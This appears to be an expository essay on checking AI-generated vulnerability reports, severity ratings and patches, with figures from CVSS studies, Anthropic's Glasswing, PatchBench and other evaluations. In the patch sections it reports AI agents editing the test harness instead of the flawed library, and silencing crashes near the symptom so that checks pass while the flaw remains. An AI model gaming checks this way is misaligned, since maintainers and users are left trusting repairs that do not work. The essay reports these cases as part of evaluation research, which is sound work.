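The result is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, a steeper impact formula applies, lower privileges count for more, and the total is multiplied by 1.08. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

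Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet read all of a website's private data but change nothing. High confidentiality impact has a weight of 0.56, so the impact is 3.6. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.9, and the flaw scores 7.5, which is high. If the scorer decides that a victim has to open a page first, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62 and the score drops to 6.5, which is medium. If she also decides that the scope has changed, the score returns to high, at 7.4.

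A computer can check this arithmetic instantly, but the answers that go into it require judgment, and some also require knowledge of how people install and use the software.

### How far human scorers agree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each scored four short descriptions from a set of eight. The analysis focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, which experienced scorers had named as troublesome, and used FIRST's published examples as the guide to the correct answers.

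One description was of a website that stores an attacker's script and runs it for everyone who visits the page. In FIRST's examples, visiting such a page counts as user interaction, and 58% of participants agreed. On scope, participants split about 60 to 40 on all five flaws, with the majority choosing "unchanged" each time. The official answer was "changed" for two of them, so most participants got those two wrong.

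Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two they hadn't seen. Of these, 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity level from before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed level, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. The near balance suggests people were inconsistent, rather than generally stricter or more lenient than before.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a typical flaw. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and two of the four descriptions in the second round had already divided scorers in the first. The other two concerned missing precautions, which some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to force a low score.

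Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how many answers were correct, but people who used the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% had never consulted them. The median assessment took five minutes, so scoring is quick, but a second scorer may well give a different score. Wunder and colleagues also summarise an earlier survey, by Holm and Afridi in 2015, in which 384 participants used an older version of CVSS. In that survey, 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue.

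Organisations also disagree about severity. Curl's maintainers refuse to use CVSS and instead rate each flaw with one of four words, so other organisations assign the CVSS scores. Stenberg's *CVSS is dead to us* describes a flaw that the team had rated low in 2024. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored it 9.1, which counts as critical, and news sites began to report a critical flaw in curl. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 or lower, since he could get 5.3 from the CVSS calculator. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation.

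These differences are partly systematic. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared NVD scores with those from the organisations that issue CVE numbers, and found that different types of organisation tend to score differently. A company scoring a flaw in its own product is in a very different position from a government analyst scoring thousands of unfamiliar products.

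### Claude's ratings and the people who reviewed them

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported that security contractors usually agreed with the model's severity ratings. Anthropic had hired the contractors to check the model's vulnerability reports before they went to maintainers. Across 198 reports, the contractors chose the same severity level as Claude 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time.

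The next figures, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), were worse. By late May, reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. They therefore lowered almost a third of the real findings to medium or below. That could not have happened with 89% exact agreement, so the first 198 reports were evidently not typical.

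Maintainers gave even lower severity ratings. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months into the project. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Even this comparison may overstate the model's accuracy. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a maintainer's rating typically comes from a published security advisory, and a finding dismissed as just a bug would seldom get one.

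Some of the downgrades would happen with any rater. If you re-rate the findings someone rated highest, many of the errors you catch will be ratings that were too high, and a critical rating can't go any higher. People also contradict themselves quite often, as Wunder's second round showed. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a comparison of 27 findings with CVE numbers. The severities differed for 14 of them, and the model's rating was higher in 13 of those. Only one of the model's eight critical ratings stayed critical.

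The model rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long sequences of tasks, as critical because an attacker could control other customers' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 (low) because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks whose names they knew. The model also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical. An outside firm lowered that rating to high, and MinIO's own team, who knew best what access the attack required, lowered it to medium.

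The disagreement at curl was mainly about whether the findings were vulnerabilities at all. OSS Scanner had rated 44 of its 45 findings low. If "no security problem" counts as the level below low, the scanner's rating matched the maintainers' verdict exactly in only 4 of the 45 cases, but was within one level in all of them. A scanner can therefore be within one level on every finding and still be wrong about whether nearly all of them are vulnerabilities.

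"True positives" need the same care. Anthropic (2026) reported on its dashboard a true-positive rate of 94.2% for the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed by 2 November. That count includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those outside the project's threat model. Counted similarly, about 91% of the curl batch would be true positives, while curl's own figure for vulnerabilities was 11%.

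#### Why ratings drift upwards

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform, where the reporter and the software's vendor had agreed on the CVSS answers. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports, compared with 39.17% for always answering "medium". Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and when the models were shown an example first, none recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the errors were in the same direction as in Anthropic's data.

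Feng and colleagues have a good explanation for this. A rater can justify a high score with one plausible way of doing serious harm, but a low score implies that no worse way exists, which a report rarely establishes. For the same reason, it is easier to demonstrate a crash than to show that a program never crashes. This asymmetry would push a careful human's scores up too.

The wording of reports can also push severity scores up. Bug bounties usually pay more for severe flaws, so reporters describe what a flaw could lead to, and the models tended to score that possibility as if someone had demonstrated it. One report showed that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. A frontier model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and gave the flaw a severity score of 6.1. When the researchers reorganised the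 report to separate observations from claims, the same model gave it 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, and it didn't settle questions that the reports left open.

*Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), from the colour-management library Little CMS, describes a cruder experiment by the library's maintainer. He added a comment to some safe code saying it could overflow. Within days he began receiving reports of a "high importance vulnerability" there, with no steps to reproduce it.

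### Severity and the chance of an attack

A severity score measures how bad a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. Wunder and colleagues note that FIRST warns against using CVSS as a measure of risk, but 56% of their participants used it in risk assessment. A severe flaw in a program with forty users may never attract an attacker, while a moderate one in a popular router can be worth a lot of effort to exploit.

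FIRST has a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), that estimates the probability that someone will exploit each published CVE flaw in the next 30 days. It updates these estimates daily, and people can check them against what attackers later do. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a probability of 2% each, attackers should exploit about 20 of them within 30 days. If they exploit 200, the estimates were much too low. The estimates also need to be higher for flaws that attackers are more likely to exploit, since a system that gave every flaw the average rate would pass the first test but be useless for ranking flaws.

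Severity ratings can't be tested in a comparable way, because a critical rating may be right about what an attack would do even if nobody ever exploits the flaw. Even for EPSS, the data on attacks is incomplete, because an undetected attack counts as no attack. EPSS also can't help a maintainer with a new private report, because it covers only flaws with a published CVE entry.

People who know how the software is used can decide which findings to handle first. The reports described in the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* rank findings by both severity and how people deploy the software, so that volunteers don't waste time on a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches.

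### Policy or fact?

One could argue that whether a bug counts as a vulnerability is a matter of policy. Curl's team could decide that any crash caused by a malicious server is a vulnerability, and some of the 36 "just bugs" might change category without any change to the code. On this view, the maintainers defined a vulnerability differently from the scanner, as they were entitled to, but didn't find a factual error in its reports, so it makes little sense to ask how accurate the scanner was.

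Policy explains some of these disagreements, but others are about facts. Whether an attacker needs a privileged credential to exploit the Temporal flaw is a factual question, and the answer accounts for much of the difference between a critical and a low rating. Once a project has written down its policy, whether a finding falls under it can also be a factual question. For example, a stranger or a program can check whether a crash requires a crafted command line.

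The scanners in *not a security issue* read curl's policy file along with the code and demoted a whole class of real bugs, including the crash from the giant configuration file, before a person had to look at them. The developer found less noise than in similar scans of projects without a written policy. He thinks the reasons for each exclusion matter as much as the list, because they let a reader apply a rule to cases its writers hadn't thought of. Anthropic says its commercial scanner similarly uses the project's threat model to set severity, so the same type of flaw can get different ratings in different programs.

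This was one person's informal trial, and he gives no error rates. Curl's policy was also public in November, when OSS Scanner presented 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. A written rule can't settle every case when it uses words like "small" (for memory leaks) or asks for "special circumstances" (for crashes), and the policy acknowledges that people may argue about what the documentation means. The list of exclusions has grown from sixteen entries in May to nineteen.

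Written reasons could make the remaining judgments easier to review. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) argues that an automated severity rating should come with supporting evidence. A reviewer could then look up the line of code that supposedly lets an attacker in without a password, which is far easier than judging whether a score of 7.5 is right. Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, instead asks reporters to leave out severity ratings.

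People can already make some severity judgments quickly. Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and to keep only high and critical ones private until a fix is ready. Stenberg says that over the last few years the team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high severity. The hard decisions are mostly about whether a flaw is low severity or not a security problem. Mistaking a serious flaw for a medium one would be worse, because attackers could read about it before users had a fix. Stenberg considers that risk small and says reporters who understate their own findings are basically unheard of.

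## Does the patch fix the flaw?

AI tools that report vulnerabilities often suggest patches too, as OSS Scanner did for curl. The maintainer then has to decide whether to add the patch to a program that other people rely on.

Accepting a patch means believing that no input can still trigger the flaw and that the program otherwise works as it should. Both claims cover all possible inputs, so a few successful runs can't prove them. Researchers therefore call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it removes the cause of the vulnerability and keeps the program's intended behaviour. Deleting the feature that contains the flaw often produces a plausible patch, but seldom a correct one, because it usually removes intended behaviour too.

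### Six checks in order of cost

| Check | What it costs | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The patched program compiles | Seconds to minutes of computing | Almost everything |
| The reproducer no longer works | Usually seconds of computing | Other inputs may reach the same flaw |
| The project's existing tests pass | Computing time | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Related crashing inputs fail too | Minutes to hours of fuzzing | Inputs the fuzzer missed, and errors that cause no crash |
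| Ordinary inputs give the same results as with a trusted fix | Little computing, but somebody has to write the trusted fix | Inputs nobody ran, and mistakes in the trusted fix |
| An expert confirms that the cause is gone | Roughly 15 to 45 minutes of skilled work | The expert's own mistakes, and unclear requirements |

A reproducer can stop working for reasons unrelated to the flaw, such as the patch breaking the test setup. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that guards against this by removing the patch and running the reproducer again. If the reproducer doesn't start working again, the system rejects the result.

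That precaution wouldn't catch every false success. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) shows a patch in which an AI agent changed the test harness instead of the library. The test no longer crashed, but the flaw remained for everyone who used the library.

Existing tests mostly cover behaviour that the developers thought of before they knew about the flaw. They are also weaker evidence if the agent used them while writing the patch, since it may have fitted the patch to the tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with AI-written tests. Of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed these tests, 50 (22%) failed other tests that the researchers had held back. After the model revised its patches using the results of the first set, 251 passed that set, but 64 of them (26%) failed the held-back tests.

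A fuzzer looks for related crashing inputs by trying many variations on the reproducer. An AI agent can also search for another way to trigger the flaw. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) set one agent to repair 101 known vulnerabilities and another to attack the repaired programs. In 41% of the runs, the attacker found another way to trigger the flaw after the patch had blocked the original reproducer. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Stronger models might write better patches, but they might also find more ways around them.

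Comparing the AI-patched program with a version that has a trusted fix can reveal wrong results that don't cause a crash. Researchers can do this for vulnerabilities that developers have already repaired, but a maintainer with a new vulnerability has no trusted fix. She can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but a correct repair sometimes changes the program's results on purpose, so a difference doesn't prove that the patch is wrong.

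### How an agent silenced a crash in mruby

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI repair of CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. Both follow the same rule for passing values to a function. The compiler passes up to 14 values separately, but packs 15 or more into one list, which the virtual machine unpacks.

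For one kind of assignment, the compiler applied the wrong limit and left 15 values unpacked. The virtual machine expected a list, so it treated an ordinary value as a list's memory address and tried to read from there. The sanitizer caught the bad read and reported a crash in the virtual machine. The compiler had already finished, so nothing in the crash report pointed to it.

Mruby's developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The AI agent instead added a check at the point where the virtual machine crashed, to make sure the value was a list. The reproducer no longer caused the crash, so a test based only on the reproducer would have counted the flaw as fixed.

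But the compiler still produced the wrong instructions. Other parts of the virtual machine that read values the same way had no such check and could still make a bad read. And if the first of the 15 values was a list, it passed the new check. The virtual machine then treated that list as the complete set of values and calculated a wrong answer without crashing. In that case the patched program is harder to test than the original, because a sanitizer can detect a bad read but not a wrong answer.

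### PatchBench

Shen and colleagues suspected that such patches were common. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in an older collection of 300 vulnerabilities when the only test was the original reproducer. But 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. Even where the developers had made their repair outside the crash stack, 64% of Codex's patches changed a function on it.

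Some agents may also have memorised the developers' patches. The vulnerabilities were public, and about a quarter of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' own. This makes a high score harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove memorisation, since two programmers may well write the same missing check.

PatchBench is a set of 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, designed to avoid both problems. Shen and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities that developers had repaired outside the functions on the crash stack. They moved each flaw into a newer version of the program and rewrote the code around it so that a memorised patch would no longer fit. To get a reference fix they trusted for each task, they examined every official repair by hand, discarded tasks where the repair had missed the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the others.

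The first test of a patch ran the patched program on a collection of crashing inputs, typically a few dozen, produced by twenty minutes of fuzzing per task. The second test ran it on ordinary inputs and required the same results as the program with the reference fix, with no new sanitizer errors. The patched program also had to pass every project test that the reference version passed.

They tested 11 combinations of agent and model, including the top three systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The table shows five of the 11 and the overall average.

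| Agent and model | Blocks the reproducer | Blocks all the crashing inputs | Also keeps the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

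Judging patches only by whether they blocked the reproducer made agents look, on average, 1.83 times as successful as they were. It also ranked agents wrongly. OpenHands with GPT-5 blocked far more reproducers than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

Codex wrote 81 patches that blocked the reproducer but failed a later check. As in the mruby case, 41 of them added a narrow test near the crash that other inputs could avoid. Some agents instead removed too much code. In nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, one agent prevented an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

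Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent.

These success rates are lower than one should expect for an average vulnerability, because PatchBench selects tasks in which the crash report wouldn't lead the agent to the cause. In the older collection, only 92 of the 300 vulnerabilities (31%) had official repairs outside the crash stack. PatchBench is therefore better evidence of how much a reproducer can miss than of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

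Its own checks also missed some errors. Shen and colleagues reviewed the patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% of Codex's still left part of the cause in place. Excluding those patches would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%.

### What experts find after the automatic checks

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, compared Codex with their own repair agent, Kumushi, on 178 vulnerabilities that they had not selected for distance from the crash. Both agents ran on GPT-5.2. Codex produced 174 patches that blocked the reproducer and passed the project's tests. Twelve hours of fuzzing per vulnerability then showed that 21 of these were incomplete. Human reviewers judged that 34 of the remaining 153 suppressed the symptom without repairing the cause. This left 119 sound repairs, or 68% of the 174 patches.

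The two agents did almost equally well on the automatic checks, with 153 patches from Codex and 152 from Kumushi left after fuzzing. But the reviewers, who didn't know which agent had written which patch, preferred Kumushi's on 68 of the 144 vulnerabilities that both had apparently repaired and Codex's on 39, and considered the other 37 pairs equally good. The reviewers, three per patch, were graduate students with experience in security research, so some of their verdicts may be wrong too.

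Experts found more errors in patches for the AI Cyber Challenge. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave its 63 vulnerabilities, with working reproducers, to two baseline agents: Claude Code and a simpler one called MultiRetrieval. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 vulnerabilities, and MultiRetrieval's for 57. Two experts then found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong. The models dated from 2025, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

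The agents made several kinds of mistakes. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, they often set an arbitrary limit on the number of iterations instead of fixing the loop. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges of images the wrong colours. Another removed an instruction that freed memory, so the program's memory use slowly grew. Some mistakes came from a lack of subject knowledge, such as trusting the length stated in a network message before the program had verified it.

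Reviewing the patches cost much more than writing them. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and checking them took one person-week. If that means 40 hours, the review took about 45 minutes for each of the 53 vulnerabilities, or about 73 minutes for each correct patch. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed for a security engineer, the review would cost $2,880, or 24 times the fees. A maintainer who knows the code might be quicker than these reviewers, who were establishing answers for a study. Wang, Basque and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 minutes per patch.

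The systems that competed in the final had very different success rates:

| Team | Share of submitted patches that were correct | Points from patches |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 100% | 54.3 |
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 171.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 100.9 |
| Theori | 31.7% | 101.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 68.8 |

Zhang and colleagues warn that Shellphish's 100% does not mean the problem is solved. They attribute it to strict filtering, including five minutes of fuzzing on each patched program, and to the particular vulnerabilities the system patched. Shellphish earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's points for patches, partly because technical problems held its system back. Its precision was perfect, but the points suggest that its recall was much lower.

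The two lowest figures, for Theori and Fuzzing Brain, don't describe how their systems usually performed, because each team submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several reproducers, fuzz the patched program or have a model review the result. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits still got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

Zheng and colleagues audited patches that had passed only the reproducer test. They ran three repair tools, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on 101 memory-safety flaws and inspected every patch that stopped the crash.

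| Tool | Stopped the crash | Acceptable on inspection | Equivalent to the developers' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 |

Altogether, 74 of the 132 patches (56%) were acceptable, and only 26 (20%) did the same job as the developers' repair. "Acceptable" is a lenient standard that includes patches that block the dangerous memory access but may quietly mishandle malformed input. Zheng and colleagues built CodeMechanic themselves, so there is more reason for caution about the comparison between the tools than about the general result.

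### When experts can't decide

Some patches remain in doubt even after an expert has studied them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines repairs of ordinary bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks from Python projects. Three AI tools produced 877 patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed for the original repair. When the researchers ran all the projects' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

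They then used their own tool, PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that give different results for the AI patch and the human patch. It found such tests for 260 AI patches (29.6%). The researchers inspected a sample of 77 of these patches, using the bug report, the human patch and the test results. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

Usually the bug report didn't say enough about what the program should do. One report concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which failed when users tried to save a figure in a certain format. The human patch and the AI patch both made saving work, but they differed in what happened to a part of the figure called the canvas. It was still available after reloading with the human patch and empty with the AI patch. Nobody had written down whether users needed the canvas, so the researchers couldn't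 judge whether the AI patch was correct.

The researchers picked their sample from 260 patches that already looked suspicious, so the two-thirds they couldn't decide (51 cases) can't be applied to AI patches in general. If the sample was typical of those 260, about 20% of all 877 patches would be undecidable and at least 8% wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues rightly warn that such estimates depend on how well the sample represents the rest.

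Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 35 professional developers rated 189 patches, five ratings per patch. All five ratings agreed for 118 patches (62%). Adding tests can create the opposite error, rejecting a valid repair because it differs from the reference in some unimportant way. Researchers strengthening SWE-bench Verified found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks enforced details of the reference repair, and they had to revise or remove those tests.

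The developers in that study didn't maintain the programs in question, and maintainers may know better what their own code should do. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which their projects had accepted years before. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

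Not all of the rejected half were defective. Maintainers rejected some changes over style and the project's coding standards, which matter less in an urgent security repair, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor can usually respond to criticism and try again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the changes were to ordinary software. The study is good evidence that a change can pass tests without satisfying a maintainer, but weak evidence about the error rate of current security patches.

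Part of judging a security patch is often clearer than in the Matplotlib case, because nobody wants an attacker to be able to write outside a program's memory. But judging whether the program still behaves as intended is as hard as it is for any other software.

### Human patches and temporary repairs

These results would be less worrying if human patches were no better, and developers do write incomplete patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues found demonstrable gaps in the official patches for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities they studied. Developers later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the first patch. The true share of incomplete human patches could be higher or lower, because the researchers could use only vulnerabilities they could reproduce.

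They also tested patches that Claude Code had written in a single attempt, without a reproducer. On average, these blocked 78% of the tested attacks that the official patches blocked, and 42% of those that the official patches missed. The AI patches were therefore better than the human ones against some attacks, but not an adequate replacement for them.

Human patches are imperfect, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from AI patches. Defects in human patches also make AI patches harder to check, because the official fix used for comparison may be wrong. An AI patch could then fail because it handles a case the developers overlooked, or pass because it misses the same case. Shen and colleagues therefore had to examine each official fix before using it.

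An incomplete repair can still be worth releasing. CodeMechanic finds the memory access that goes out of bounds and adds a guard that shuts the program down just before it happens, without trying to remove the cause of the flaw. An attacker may still be able to crash the program but can't use that access to corrupt its memory and possibly take control. If a full repair will take weeks, many users would gladly accept the risk of crashes in the meantime, but this would be a poor choice for a program that must never stop, such as the controller of a medical device.

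A guard is also easier to review than a general repair, because the reviewer only has to decide whether one condition is right, not how the whole program should behave. Even so, 17 of CodeMechanic's 51 guards were unacceptable. Some set the limits too tightly and would have shut the program down on valid input. Another contained a memory address from one run, so it might not have worked the next time. The greater risk is that somebody mistakes a temporary guard for the full repair and closes the report.

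### The cheap and expensive parts

Maintainers can often reject a bad patch quickly, because one input that still crashes the program or one test that newly fails can be enough. A computer can look for both overnight without taking up any of their time. Accepting a patch takes more work, because the absence of a failure may only mean that nobody tried the right input. With vulnerability reports, by contrast, refuting is slower than confirming.

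More computing reduces some of the work of checking patches. In the Kumushi study, 12 hours of fuzzing eliminated 21 of Codex's patches before anyone had to read them, though reviewers then rejected another 34. Computing doesn't help much when the intended behaviour is unclear, as it was for the 51 undecided patches in the PatchDiff sample. Someone who can speak for the project has to decide what the intended behaviour is, preferably by writing tests and documentation before the patch arrives.

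Some members of curl's security team had three hours a week for the project. If each patch took 16 to 45 minutes to review, that would be enough time for 4 to 11 patches, with none left to correct the bad ones.

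## Is the code free of flaws?

A correct patch removes one vulnerability, but people who depend on a program also want to know whether it contains others. An auditor or scanner may find nothing, but a claim that the code is free of flaws must hold for every input and every configuration. A program with just 20 on/off build options has more than a million configurations (2²⁰), and any of them may contain a flaw that the others don't.

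A maintainer can check a reported crash by running one file, but has nothing to run when the report is "I found nothing." An auditor who spent six weeks on the code and an AI agent that gave up after three files can both submit that report. The obvious way to tell them apart is to repeat the search. If the second search also finds nothing, the search has been done twice and the maintainer still can't be sure the code is free of flaws.

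### What a clean search is worth

Random testing at least allows a calculation. John Regehr, a computer scientist, tested a C compiler that Claude had written by feeding it randomly generated programs and checking whether it translated them correctly. After a coding agent had fixed 11 bugs, an overnight run of about 200,000 tests found no more mistranslations. If each test has a probability *p* of exposing a mistake, then

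chance that *n* independent tests all pass = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that all *n* tests pass drops below 5% once the failure rate *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, which for 200,000 tests is 1 in 67,000. The compiler therefore probably mistranslates fewer than 1 in 67,000 of the programs that this generator writes. That is reassuring for someone whose programs resemble the tests, but much less so against attackers, who don't choose inputs at random and may need only one that fails.

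The calculation also assumes that the tests work. FuzzingBrain (2026) audited 586 test harnesses from 70 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and filed 53 fixes. Repairing broken harnesses exposed two real bugs, so some earlier clean results had come from faulty tests.

Even a week of well-run fuzzing without a crash is weak evidence that code is free of logic flaws like the online shop's double discount. Logic flaws rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

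People can look for logic flaws by reading the code, which is one reason projects pay for repeated audits. The compression library zlib had already been through public assessments when the security company 7ASecurity reviewed it in December 2025 and January 2026. Six senior auditors spent 32 working days on the review.

Repeat searches are most useful when the searcher or the method has improved. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

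Curl has thousands of test cases and a long history of outside scrutiny, yet by November 2026, when Stenberg wrote *curl on OSS-Scanner*, its team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Its bug bounty had rewarded the same number over about six years. More people were searching in 2026, with better tools. The code also changes by about 11 commits a day, so an audit starts to go out of date as soon as it ends. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81. Most of the other 67 were presumably not memory errors, which are the flaws that fuzzing with a sanitizer is best at finding.

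These numbers don't mean that curl is unusually dangerous. A project that searched less would have confirmed fewer vulnerabilities and looked safer.

### What human reviewers miss

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These were of three well-known types, including SQL injection, in which a visitor's text runs as a database command. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones weren't reliably better. Unlike a maintainer, the developers were new to the code, but the application was far smaller than most real programs.

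In a later experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many who missed the flaw found it after the researchers warned them that it was there, but 60 participants still didn't. The warning gave them a specific claim to check, which is easier than deciding whether the code has any flaws at all. Developers in another study said that most companies expect them to catch security problems during review but don't train them to do it.

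Adding reviewers helps, but probably less than it would if they missed flaws independently. Five independent reviewers, each with a 50% chance of noticing a flaw, would all miss it only about 3% of the time. In practice, a subtle flaw is hard for everybody to notice, so all five tend to miss the same ones.

### Planting flaws to measure a search

A project can test how thorough a search is by hiding known flaws in the code beforehand. The share that the searcher finds is an estimate of recall. Suppose a project plants 20 flaws, and an auditor finds 15 of them along with 10 real ones. If she finds real flaws at the same rate, then

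real flaws in total = 10 / 0.75 ≈ 13

and about three remain. Twenty planted flaws is a small sample, however. The 95% interval for her recall runs from 51% to 91%, which would leave anywhere from one to ten.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, planted 124 security flaws in 31 chip designs. A simple test generator that used no AI caught 36 of them with 32 test steps, 75 with 64 and 78 with 128. The last doubling found only three more flaws and left 46 (37%) undetected. Someone who didn't know the total could have seen new findings slow down and wrongly concluded that the search was nearly complete.

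They also explain that, to detect an alteration, a test must both run the altered part of the design and recognise the resulting behaviour as wrong. Tests can therefore cover a high share of the code and still have low recall.

The method's main weakness is that planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Xiao and colleagues accepted a flaw only after showing that a permitted input could trigger it and that the effect was visible from outside. They warn that a caught flaw may not correspond to a practical attack. People can also plant only mistakes they have thought of, while a flaw that has survived years of testing may be one that nobody thought of. If the auditor in the example found 40% of the real flaws, 15 would remain, and she could not tell this from her score on the planted ones.

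### Proofs that a program can check

A mathematical proof can cover every input without trying any of them. The approach is called formal verification, and it has four parts:

1. A specification states exactly what the program must or must not do, for example that it never writes outside its own memory.
2. A model describes mathematically what each of the program's instructions does.
3. A person or an AI system writes a proof that the program, as the model describes it, meets the specification.
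4. A proof checker, which is a fairly small program, goes through the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

The reader doesn't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an excellent task for language models. If a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. A claim that the code has no flaws is then like the bicycle lock, because the proof is hard to find but quick to check.

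Checking whether code is free of flaws used to take a prohibitive amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The 20 person-years come to roughly four hours of expert work per line of C.

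### 123 libraries in a few weeks

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the formal verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

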